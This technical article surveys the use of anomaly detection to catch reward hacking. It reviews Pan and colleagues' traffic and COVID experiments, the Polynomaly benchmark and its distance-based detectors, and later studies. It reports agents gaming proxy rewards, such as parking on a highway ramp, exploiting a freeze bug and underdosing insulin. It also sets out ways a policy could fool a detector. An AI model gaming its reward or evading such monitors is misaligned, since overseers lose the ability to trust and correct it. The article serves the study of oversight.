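# Anomaly detection as a way to catch proxy gaming and reward hacking

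## Why reward hacking might be detectable as an anomaly

Reward hacking, which some researchers call proxy gaming, happens when an AI agent earns a high reward while doing badly at the real task. An agent is a program that acts in some environment. If it learns by trial and error, it receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training pushes it towards whatever brings more reward, even when the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want.

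Anomaly detection is the branch of machine learning that looks for cases unlike those in a reference set. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, connects it to reward hacking in his course Introduction to ML Safety. The proposal is to compare an agent's behaviour with that of an agent people already trust, and to treat a large difference as a warning of reward hacking.

An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The *true reward* measures what the designers want. It is often impractical to measure during training, or nobody can observe it regularly, so designers train the agent on a *proxy reward*, a stand-in that they can compute. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers may care about users' well-being but train it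 on clicks and hours watched because they can count those.

### The highway merge

Pan and colleagues' main example comes from a traffic simulator in which cars on a ramp try to join a highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars. The policy being trained controls the merging car. It observes the position and velocity of that car and its nearest neighbours, and sets the car's acceleration. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy reward is the mean velocity of the cars. This seems a reasonable substitute, since faster traffic should get people home sooner.

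Small networks learn to merge the car onto the highway, which slows traffic slightly, while larger networks learn to stop it on the ramp and leave it there. Stopping earns a higher proxy reward, the mean speed of all the cars, because the highway traffic doesn't have to slow down. As an invented example, suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, the twenty slow to 22 metres per second and it drives at 20, for a mean of about 21.9. If it stops, the twenty continue at 25 and the mean is about 23.8, even though the stopped car counts as zero.

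The fault here is that velocity and commute time are different quantities, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological misspecification. The sensors worked and the simulator computed the mean correctly. They distinguish this fault from misweighting, where the proxy contains the right quantities but gives one too little importance (such as a small penalty for hard acceleration), and from errors of scope, where the proxy covers too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

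### More capable agents and sudden changes

The merge example used one of nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested across four simulated environments: traffic, regulating social distancing during a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and then measured the true reward, varying the number of parameters in the networks by two to four orders of magnitude. The true reward fell in five of the nine pairs of proxy and true reward. In four of those five, the fall was a *phase transition*, in which the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at some level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply.

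| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalty for health costs too small | No | No |
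| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of expected cost | Yes | No |

The count doesn't measure how common reward hacking is, because Pan and colleagues designed the faulty proxies themselves. It also leaves out some cases. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did, after both rewards had initially improved. With the shooting penalty, larger networks generally flew better and scored more points, but some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

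Phase transitions are the main reason for wanting a detector. If a developer trains a series of larger and larger networks and measures the true reward of each, the results below the threshold give little sign of the coming drop, so extrapolating from them will miss it. A developer who can see only the proxy is worse off, because the proxy reward climbs quickly at the transition and the new agent looks like a success. In other experiments the proxy reward stayed roughly constant, including one where Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more finely and the true reward declined.

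A designer can't rule out reward hacking by checking beforehand that the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 rollouts (a rollout is one run of a policy in its environment) for a policy from the first one per cent of training and for the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, though lower after training, and reward hacking still occurred. A correlation describes only the situations that a particular policy gets into, and further training can lead the policy into different ones.

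The correlation between proxy and true rewards was still informative. Pairs with very high correlation showed no reward hacking, and the only tested pair with negative correlation showed the most. That pair was the highway merge with velocity in place of commute time, so the standard illustration of reward hacking is atypical in this respect.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

An anomaly detector gives each case an *anomaly score*, which should be higher the less the case resembles the trusted ones. The detector flags every case that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems, but it also produces more false positives, which are acceptable cases flagged by mistake.

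Suppose three problematic policies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two acceptable ones score 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three problems with no false positives. A threshold of 0.3 catches all three but also flags an acceptable policy. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed problem would do and how much time people have to check false alarms.

Researchers usually want to compare detectors without settling that question, so they use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of problems caught against the share of acceptable cases wrongly flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen problematic case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The five policies above form six such pairs, and the problematic policy scores higher in five of them, so the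 AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scoring gives 50%, and a figure well below that means the detector tends to score acceptable cases higher than problematic ones. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists for the cases tested, but an operator still has to choose one for a new system, which is harder when nobody has examples of the failure yet.

### What the course proposes

In machine learning, anomaly detection is often applied to inputs. For example, a classifier for animal photographs should flag an X-ray as unlike its training data. The Introduction to ML Safety course also applies the idea to policies, in a lecture called "Detecting Emergent Behavior". The lecture is in the part of the course on monitoring, which *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* defines as research that reduces exposure to hazards and identifies them before they grow. The announcement gives proxy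 gaming as an example of behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed, and says the course will cover anomaly detection methods for finding it. The course's *Schedule* lists Goodhart's law among the lecture's topics. This is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it.

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer's review of the lectures, describes a detector from the course that compares the policy trained on the proxy with a trusted policy and uses the distance between them as an indication of how much gaming is going on.

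Pan and colleagues took the same approach in 2022 when they built Polynomaly, a benchmark for testing such detectors. They define a trusted policy as one that people have verified to have acceptable, but not maximal, reward. They thank Hendrycks, who is not a co-author, for discussing the experiments and giving feedback on the writing.

In the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) used the mean-velocity example to argue that a model often behaves unusually when it games its proxy, and that a good detector could pick this up. The detector could then pass the case to a human reviewer or force the agent onto a conservative fallback policy. He also wanted to catch the gaming as early as possible.

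An anomaly score can separate reward hacking from acceptable policies only if hacking looks different from trusted behaviour and acceptable policies look fairly similar to it. The highway merge would seem to meet the first condition, since a stationary car is not normal driving, but two of the three detectors for which Pan and colleagues report results scored close to chance on it. The second condition is more doubtful. The trusted policy is only moderately good, so a policy that improves on it will also differ from it, and distance alone cannot show whether the difference is an improvement or harmful.

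In the COVID environment, the larger network imposed restrictions sooner than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as reward hacking because their true reward includes a political cost, since the public may resent strict rules when it sees few signs of illness. Without that cost in the reward, the same unusual behaviour would count as good policy.

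### Detecting the gaming or repairing the proxy

In the talk, Hendrycks described two responses to proxy gaming, which are to detect it and to make the proxy more robust. The proxy is often a neural network trained to predict human judgments, and such networks make mistakes. Training optimizes the policy for high scores, so the policy acts as an adversary of the proxy and tends towards behaviour that the proxy scores too highly. A more robust proxy would make fewer of these errors, leaving less to exploit.

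Hendrycks described a way to study this, crediting it to John Schulman and colleagues. Researchers train a "gold standard" model on real human comparisons, then use its outputs to train a weaker model, the proxy. They then optimise a policy against the proxy. Because the gold model can score everything the policy produces, the researchers can see when its scores diverge from the proxy's.

This kind of robustness is hard to achieve. In a post on open research problems, Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple dataset of handwritten digits. Robustness would also do little for the highway merge, because the proxy there, mean velocity, contains no errors to remove. The designers would have to notice that they had picked the wrong quantity. A detector needs only a trusted policy to compare against, so the designers can use one without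 knowing what is wrong with the proxy.

Pan and colleagues suggest adding the detector to the training objective, so that the agent loses reward for anomalous behaviour. They point out that the policy would then be optimising against the detector as well, and that the detector would have to withstand this. The detector would become part of the proxy, and the policy could game it too. Developers can avoid some of this pressure by using the detector only to check finished policies, but they would then find problems later.

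### An objection from a course participant

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* calls the idea of detecting proxy gaming strange, because a model that games its proxy is doing exactly what it was rewarded for, and the mistake lies with whoever wrote the reward. On this view, a proxy gaming detector would simply measure how well the programmer had specified the goal.

In a reply published with the review, Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, described two measures of success. One is expensive, such as asking a large group of people what they think, and the other is cheap, such as a reward model (a network trained to predict what people would say). He said that a tool that detected when the two diverge, without using the expensive one, could help a lot.

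The reviewer is right that the fault originates in the specification, but the results on network size suggest that the detector measures more than the specification's quality. Policies trained on the same mean-velocity reward drove acceptably when their networks were small and blocked the ramp when they were large. A detector that tells these policies apart is measuring how each one behaves under that reward, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to deploy it.

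The strength of Woodside's reply depends on the application. In the highway merge, the true reward is not very expensive to measure, because a city could time some commutes. The political cost of a lockdown and the well-being of a recommender system's users are much harder to observe. In those cases, the trusted policy substitutes for the missing measurement. People check that one policy carefully, and the detector then compares the behaviour of new policies with that of the trusted one. The comparison is useful only to the extent that differences in behaviour accompany a loss of true reward.

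## How the 2022 detectors compare a policy with a trusted one

In Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues' benchmark, a detector receives a trusted policy and a set of other policies. Without access to the true reward, it has to predict whether each of the other policies has an acceptable or a problematic true reward. Pan and colleagues supplied several simple detectors as baselines for other researchers to try to beat.

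### Building the benchmark

The policies come from the traffic and COVID simulators, two of the four environments in the reward hacking experiments. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on faulty proxies in both simulators.

They then estimated each policy's true reward by averaging it over 5 to 32 rollouts. The reward varies between rollouts because a policy usually picks its actions at random from the probabilities it computes. Averaging divides the standard error by the square root of the number of rollouts, so the error is about 45% of the standard deviation of single-rollout rewards with 5 rollouts and about 18% with 32.

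One of the authors labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies. Pan and colleagues dropped the ambiguous ones, which left five subtasks:

| Environment | Type of fault in the proxy reward | Policies | Problematic | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, highway merge | Misweighting | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Traffic, highway merge | Scope | 16 | 9 | 7 |
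| Traffic, highway merge | Ontological | 23 | 7 | 16 |
| Traffic, bottleneck | Misweighting | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| COVID | Ontological | 13 | 6 | 7 |

In the third row, mean velocity replaces commute time. An "anomaly" here is a policy that behaves unlike the trusted one. It need not be rare, since problematic policies are the majority in three of the five subtasks.

The trusted policy in each subtask is a small or medium-sized network. Pan and colleagues chose these because their smaller networks had reached a reasonable true reward without reward hacking. A developer would have something similar in practice, such as an older, less capable system whose behaviour people have had time to check.

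### From rollouts to an anomaly score

The detectors all follow the same procedure for an unknown policy:

1. Run the unknown policy in its environment, for 5 rollouts in traffic or 32 in COVID.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or at every step in COVID, take the state that the unknown policy has reached and compute the probabilities it assigns to its possible actions.
3. Give the same state to the trusted policy and compute its probabilities too. The trusted policy doesn't act on them, and the unknown policy stays in control for the rest of the rollout.
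4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Combine the distances into a single anomaly score by taking either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

A large distance at some step means the trusted policy would probably have acted differently in that situation. Pan and colleagues measured distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. They report results for three detectors, one using the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence, one using the mean Hellinger distance and one using the range of the Hellinger distance.

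The amount of data differs considerably between the environments. In COVID, 32 rollouts of 200 steps would give 6,400 comparisons for each policy. In traffic, there are fewer rollouts and the detector samples a tenth of the steps, so it can miss a brief change in behaviour. If the change lasts five steps of a rollout and could start at any point, the detector has a one in two chance of sampling it.

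### The distance at one step

Let P be the unknown policy's probabilities at some state and Q the trusted policy's, so that P(a) is the probability that the unknown policy takes action a. For a finite set of actions, the Hellinger distance as Pan and colleagues define it is:

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

The sum runs over all actions. The result is 0 when the two policies assign identical probabilities and 1 when no action has nonzero probability under both. Most textbooks call this quantity the *squared* Hellinger distance and use "Hellinger distance" for its square root.

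The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with a mixture of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / M(a))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another. If a detector computed KL(P‖Q) directly, a single action that the unknown policy sometimes takes and the trusted policy never takes would make the distance infinite. The mixture M prevents this by giving some probability to every action that either policy might take, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit of information when the logarithm is natural).

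In the COVID environment, for example, the policy can tighten the restrictions, leave them alone or relax them. Suppose at some step the unknown policy assigns these actions the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), while the trusted policy assigns (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The unknown policy will probably tighten the restrictions, while the trusted one would probably relax them.

| | Tighten | Leave | Relax | Sum |
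|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown policy, P | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Trusted policy, Q | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mixture, M | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (√P − √Q)² | 0.152 | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.276 |
| P ln(P/M) | 0.309 | −0.041 | −0.139 | 0.130 |
| Q ln(Q/M) | −0.162 | 0.058 | 0.243 | 0.139 |

The Hellinger distance is half of 0.276, or about 0.138. The textbook version is the square root of this, about 0.37. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of 0.130 and 0.139, or about 0.134 nats.

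The two results are close, as is typical. When P and Q are similar, the two formulas have the same leading term, so they give nearly the same number. They differ most when the policies have little in common, because one has a maximum of 1 and the other a maximum of 0.693. Detectors that average these distances will therefore often rank policies in much the same order.

Both measures leave out information that a person would want. They are symmetric, so if the policies in the example swapped probabilities, with the trusted one favouring tighter rules, the distance would still be 0.138. They also treat the actions as unordered labels. Suppose the trusted policy tightens the rules, leaves them alone or relaxes them with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). An unknown policy that prefers to leave the rules alone, at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), is then as far from it as one that prefers to relax them, at (0.1,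 0.1, 0.8). Neither measure accounts for the stakes, so a disagreement on a quiet day counts as much as one at the peak of an outbreak.

### Distances between accelerations

In the highway merge, the action is an acceleration, which can vary continuously. For continuous actions the sums in the formulas become integrals. Policies for this kind of control commonly output a normal distribution, with a mean (the acceleration the policy favours) and a standard deviation (how much it varies around that). For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the squared Hellinger distance simplifies to:

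H = 1 − exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 8σ²)

The distance depends on the gap between the means relative to the spread. Suppose one policy has a mean acceleration of 0 and the other has a mean of 1 metre per second squared. The distance is about 0.12 if both have a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.39 if both have a standard deviation of 0.5.

Policies often become less random as training goes on, which can raise the distance even if their average behaviour stays the same. Two policies with no randomness are at distance 0 if they choose exactly the same acceleration and at distance 1 if they differ by any amount. The detector works best with policies that keep some randomness. An operator would have to check whether a high score comes from a real difference in driving or just from a very narrow distribution.

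### Mean or range

A rollout produces many distances, and the choice of how to combine them determines what sort of behaviour gets a high score. Consider two invented policies over a rollout of 200 steps:

| | Distance at each step | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.05 at all 200 steps | 0.05 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.5 at ten steps, 0 at the other 190 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

Policy A always differs slightly from the trusted policy, perhaps by driving a little faster. Policy B behaves exactly like the trusted policy except for one short episode, when it does something quite different. A detector that uses the mean ranks policy A as more anomalous, while one that uses the range ranks policy B higher.

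The mean is useful for detecting reward hacking that persists throughout a rollout. It dilutes short episodes, especially in long rollouts. If policy B had the same ten unusual steps in a rollout of 2,000 steps, its mean would fall to 0.0025 while its range stayed at 0.5.

The range suits hacking that occurs only when a particular opportunity arises. However, it depends only on the largest and smallest distances, so one odd state can determine the score. It also cannot detect a policy that differs from the trusted one by a large but constant amount. A policy at distance 0.9 on every step has a range of 0, the same as a perfect copy. Real policies are unlikely to be this uniform, but one that differs substantially at every step can still get a low range. The maximum would avoid this problem while still responding to short episodes of hacking.

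The range also depends on the amount of data. Adding steps or rollouts to a pool of distances can widen its range but cannot narrow it, so scores are comparable only between policies observed for the same length of time.

Squaring the Hellinger distance matters at this stage too. It doesn't affect the ranking at a single step, because a larger distance has a larger square, but it can change the ranking when distances are averaged over steps, because it gives more weight to large disagreements. Suppose one policy has a squared distance of 0.04 at each of 200 steps, and another has 0.5 at twenty steps and 0 at the rest. The means of the squared distances are 0.04 and 0.05, so the second policy looks more anomalous. With the unsquared textbook distance, the means are 0.2 and about 0.07, so the first looks much more anomalous. Anyone who reproduces these detectors with a standard software library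 should check which version it computes.

### Asking the trusted policy about unfamiliar states

The detector compares both policies in the states that the *unknown* policy reaches, because any harmful behaviour will happen there. If it compared them in the states that the trusted policy reaches, it might miss the situations where the unknown policy goes wrong.

The drawback is that the trusted policy may never have been in those states. In the highway merge, for example, a trusted policy that always merges has rarely or never stood still on the ramp while traffic passes. Its network will still output probabilities for that state, but it extrapolates them from other situations, and the people who approved the policy probably never checked how it behaves there. The network might output a firm acceleration, which would produce a large distance and a correct warning, or it might output something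 arbitrary that happens to match what the unknown policy does.

The same problem can produce false alarms. A policy that manages an outbreak better than the trusted one will reach states with fewer infections, which the trusted policy may not have encountered either. Some of the distance between the two policies would then come from the trusted policy's unreliable output in those states.

Even when the trusted policy behaves sensibly everywhere, averaging differences in actions can also understate how far another policy departs from it. Suppose a car takes a different turning from the one the trusted policy would take, then drives along the new road just as the trusted policy would have done. The two policies disagree at one step out of 200. If the distance at that step is 0.9, the mean over the rollout is only 0.0045, yet the car has ended up in a different place. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw,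 Singhal and Dragan, 2024) distinguishes comparing action distributions, as the 2022 detectors do, from comparing *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states, or of states and actions together, that it encounters when it runs. Comparing occupancy measures would register the different road as well as the turning, but it requires data on where both policies go, whereas the 2022 detectors never have to run the trusted policy.

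### What the detector requires

The procedure tests a new policy without using the true reward or the proxy reward. It needs no examples of reward hacking, and the only information it uses from the networks is their final output.

However, that output has to include the probabilities. An operator who can see only the action a policy takes would have to estimate them by presenting the same state many times and counting how often the policy chooses each action. The two policies must also share a set of actions, and the trusted policy must be able to accept as input the states that the unknown policy encounters. This could be a problem if a newer system has sensors or controls that the trusted one lacks.

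The unknown policy also has to run. Pan and colleagues ran theirs in simulation, where blocking a ramp or mismanaging an epidemic could not hurt anyone. Outside a simulator, an operator would need trials in which a bad policy can do only limited damage. The operator could instead apply the detector to records of a policy already in use, but the policy may already have done harm by then.

Finally, the detectors need a trusted policy, which people have to check by measuring its true reward or judging its behaviour directly. A mistake here would affect all later comparisons, because a detector whose reference policy hacks its reward would give low anomaly scores to other policies that hack in the same way.

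## What the 2022 detectors caught and missed

Pan and colleagues tested three detectors on the five Polynomaly subtasks. The table gives the AUROC of each (50% is chance).

| Subtask | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, ontological | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
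| Bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Across the five subtasks, the mean Jensen-Shannon detector scores from 45.2% to 88.9%, the mean Hellinger detector from 55.4% to 88.9%, and the range Hellinger detector from 57.1% to 88.1%. Their averages are about 68%, 72% and 73%, respectively, and no detector is best on every subtask.

The range does better on the two ontological subtasks, where the proxy measures the wrong thing or leaves something out, and the mean does better on the other three. One possible reason is that the harmful COVID policies tighten restrictions early, which could produce a few large disagreements in an otherwise ordinary rollout. Five subtasks are too few to tell whether this is a real pattern.

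Pan and colleagues take the variation as a sign that future detectors could beat all three. Picking the best detector for each subtask would give an average of about 81%, but that requires already knowing which policies are problematic, which is what the detector is meant to identify.

### How few policies lie behind the scores

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one problematic and one acceptable policy, that a detector orders correctly, so each published percentage corresponds to a count of pairs. The COVID subtask has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, which form 42 pairs. The range detector ordered 37 of them correctly (88.1%), and the mean Jensen-Shannon detector ordered 19 (45.2%). The bottleneck subtask has only 27 pairs, so its best score of 88.9% is 24 correct pairs, and one more or one fewer would change the score by almost four percentage points. The misweighting subtask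 on the highway merge has even fewer pairs, 21.

Random scores would get at least 37 of the 42 COVID pairs right about 1% of the time, match the best bottleneck result about 3% of the time, and match the best result on the merge misweighting subtask about 9% of the time. These figures come from counting the possible orderings and treat the policies as independent, even though many are networks of different sizes trained on the same proxy. The table contains fifteen results, so one or two at the 9% level would be unsurprising even if the detectors were useless.

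### Comparison with flagging every policy

Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). It is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

F-1 = 2 × (problematic policies flagged) / (all policies flagged + all problematic policies)

The F-1 formula does not count acceptable policies that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so a detector can get a high score by flagging every policy when most are problematic. On the merge misweighting subtask, where 7 of the 10 policies are problematic, flagging all 10 gives an F-1 score of 2 × 7 / (10 + 7), or 0.824.

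The first column of figures below applies this calculation to the published policy counts. The other columns are the reported results.

| Subtask | Flag every policy (calculated) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Highway merge, scope | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Highway merge, ontological | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.842 |
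| Bottleneck, misweighting | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| COVID, ontological | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.923 |

Five of the fifteen reported scores equal the score for flagging every policy. This is the lowest possible score, because Pan and colleagues report the maximum over all thresholds, and the lowest threshold flags every policy. Even the 0.900 on the bottleneck is a modest result. With these counts, it corresponds to flagging eleven of the twelve policies, including all nine problematic ones and two of the three acceptable ones.

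The range detector's COVID result is much better. Its F-1 score of 0.923 means that at its best threshold it caught all six problematic policies and wrongly flagged one acceptable policy. That policy must account for all five misordered pairs, so the detector scored it above five of the six problematic ones, and the AUROC would have been 100% without it.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Two detectors have reported F-1 scores of 0.646 and 0.842 on the ontological merge subtask, but no threshold can produce either score when 7 of the 23 policies are problematic. On the merge misweighting subtask, if flagging every policy were really the best option and no scores were tied, at least 6 of the 21 pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC could not exceed 71.4%. The reported values are 81.0% and 76.2%. All fifteen AUROC figures correspond to whole numbers of pairs, so they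 are probably more reliable than the F-1 scores.

### What "problematic" meant

The merge misweighting subtask is also puzzling. Seven of its 10 policies are labeled problematic in Polynomaly, but its proxy appears to be the one that penalizes acceleration too little, and Pan and colleagues reported no fall in true reward with that proxy as networks grew. In their appendix, they give it as an example of a proxy so highly correlated with the true reward that no reward hacking occurred.

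The appendix doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the labelling method might. The labeller judged each policy against the others, so the worst policies in a group could be labelled problematic even if none of them was hacking its reward. Some may have just learned the task badly. The trusted policy in this subtask has the largest of the five trusted networks, with two hidden layers of 96 units, so the weaker policies may include smaller networks.

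If that is right, the subtask tests whether a detector can find bad policies in general. This would still be useful to a developer, but the 81.0% would not be evidence about detecting reward hacking.

### Other limits of the benchmark

Relying on one labeller matters more when there are so few policies. The range detector had one false positive in COVID, and it would have had a perfect score there if the labeller had called that policy problematic. Dropping the ambiguous policies also made the task easier than it would be for a developer, who would have to decide about borderline cases too.

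The benchmark uses only the traffic and COVID simulators, so the results do not cover insulin dosing or a policy that acts on raw images, like the one in Riverraid.

Computing the maximum F-1 score also requires using the labels to choose the threshold. A developer facing an unknown failure would have to set the threshold in advance, perhaps from the scores of policies that people had already approved. Pan and colleagues did not test how well a threshold from one subtask would work on another.

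The detectors classify finished policies, so the benchmark, Polynomaly, does not measure how early they catch reward hacking. Pan and colleagues introduced the task by asking whether a detector could tell when the true reward starts to drop, but a detector could do well on Polynomaly and still flag a policy long after it had begun to hack its reward.

Identifying when reward hacking began can be a separate problem from noticing it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors on six controlled training runs in which language models earned reward for meeting lists of written criteria. The detectors had to estimate the training step at which hacking began. General-purpose coding agents often noticed the hacking, but their estimates were erratic. Some agents flagged it too early because of superficial cues, and others only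 after the model was already relying heavily on the shortcut. A purpose-built detector estimated the onset more accurately.

### Why distance and harm come apart

A policy can be far from the trusted one because it is better, and a larger or better dataset would not remove this basic difficulty. In the ontological merge subtask, for example, the trusted network has a single hidden layer of four units. A larger network might merge more smoothly and get a high anomaly score for doing so.

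Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, examined a related problem in four small grid-based games. In one, an agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus. For each game they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that hacked the reward and a policy trained on the true reward. They then reduced each policy's proxy reward by a weighted penalty for the policy's distance from the reference, and checked whether any weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward first.

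Often no weight worked. In an invented example, the reference earns a proxy reward of 10, the better policy earns 14 at a distance of 4, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 8. The better policy beats the reference only if the weight is below 1, but it beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 4. Opryshko and colleagues tried two measures of distance and two ways of making the policies random, with ten training runs for each game. In a game about collecting diamonds, they found no weight that worked in any run. In a game where the supervisor is sometimes absent, they found one in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the variant.

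This test is harder than detection because a penalty has to outweigh the extra proxy reward from hacking, whereas a detector works as long as the hacking policy is farther from the reference than the better policy is. In the invented example, a detector with a threshold of 6 would separate the two correctly. The experiment shows that a distance penalty can block improvement, but not how often a detector would confuse improvement with hacking.

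The opposite error occurs when a small change in actions does great harm. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example from the glucose simulator, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on it tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so their action probabilities are close, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

The effect builds up because the policy chooses a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Suppose two policies draw doses from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, but one mean is lower by a fifth of that standard deviation. The Hellinger distance used in Polynomaly would be about 0.005 at each step, so its mean over the day would also be about 0.005 and its range would be zero, although the patient had been underdosed all day. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty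 on differences in action probabilities can guarantee that the true reward stays above a given level.

If the trusted policy itself games the proxy, a detector will miss other policies that game it in the same way. The definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues use has a similar problem. Under that definition, a policy trained on the proxy is hacking if its true reward is lower than a base policy's, so a policy that games the proxy exactly as much as the base policy does is not counted as hacking.

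The method that Opryshko and colleagues propose does not need a trusted policy, but it has a similar weakness. During training, it rejects new experiences that would lead to behaviour the agent currently rates as worse, so the agent first has to learn those ratings from data that contains no hacking. Without this step, the method did no better than ordinary training in the box game. They also point to CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the agent already values the boosts, their method will not reject the experiences that teach it to exploit them.

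### Training against the detector

Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used in the training objective would have to be adversarially robust, meaning it keeps working even when training pushes the policy to fool it. They did not test their own detectors this way.

A policy could lower its score without behaving better. If the detector measures the range of the policy's distances from the trusted policy, keeping that distance constant would lower the score. The policy could also lower a score based on the mean distance by confining the harm to a few steps, so that the other steps bring the average down. In traffic, it might misbehave only between the steps that the detector samples, if it could keep track of them.

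Later evidence generally supports the warning. Opryshko and colleagues trained policies against a frozen reward model and, in five of seven tasks, matched the results of training on the true reward. But in one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy pushed its predicted return far above any achievable level while its true performance collapsed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that detectors used during training must go beyond "easily gameable output heuristics" and track deeper properties that are harder for a policy to manipulate.

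### Later use of the benchmark

The only published results on Polynomaly appear to be from the original three detectors, so nobody seems to have shown that another detector can beat them on the same policies. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic, COVID and glucose environments, but to compare methods of training policies rather than detectors.

The idea of treating reward hacking as an anomaly has been more influential than the dataset. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) cites Pan and colleagues' approach as the model for its own. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 synthetic records of coding agents at work, 249 of them benign. Software engineers reviewed the records, and language models read them as detectors.

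The language models found more hacks when they could compare several records. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 45% on single records and 63% on groups. Detection also improved when a larger share of the group was benign. The groups mix unlabeled hacked and benign records, so the detector has to work out what is normal, whereas a Polynomaly detector starts with a policy that people have approved.

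The TRACE metric also gives a lower score to a detector that flags everything. Deshpande and colleagues use a macro F-1 score, which averages the F-1 for hacked records with the F-1 for benign ones. Flagging all 517 records would score 0.68 on the hacked records and zero on the benign ones, for an average of about 0.34.

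## Later detectors that compare behaviour with a reference

The 2022 detectors compared a policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy, one step at a time. Later researchers also used a reference, but they changed what it was and what they compared with it.

| Object of comparison | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions a policy reaches | States and actions of a base policy | Divergence between the two distributions |
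| A reward model's internal representation of a response | Responses from before reinforcement learning | Mahalanobis distance |
| Rewards or actions in an episode | Normal episodes | How unusual the episode's statistics or action sequences are |
| A full record of an agent's work | Other records in the same group | A language model's judgement |

### The states a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures, which record where a policy goes as well as how it acts. They use the comparison as a training penalty, not as a detector. The occupancy measure of a policy π gives each pair of a state s and an action a the weight:

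μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)]

The sum runs over time steps t. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at that step, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1.

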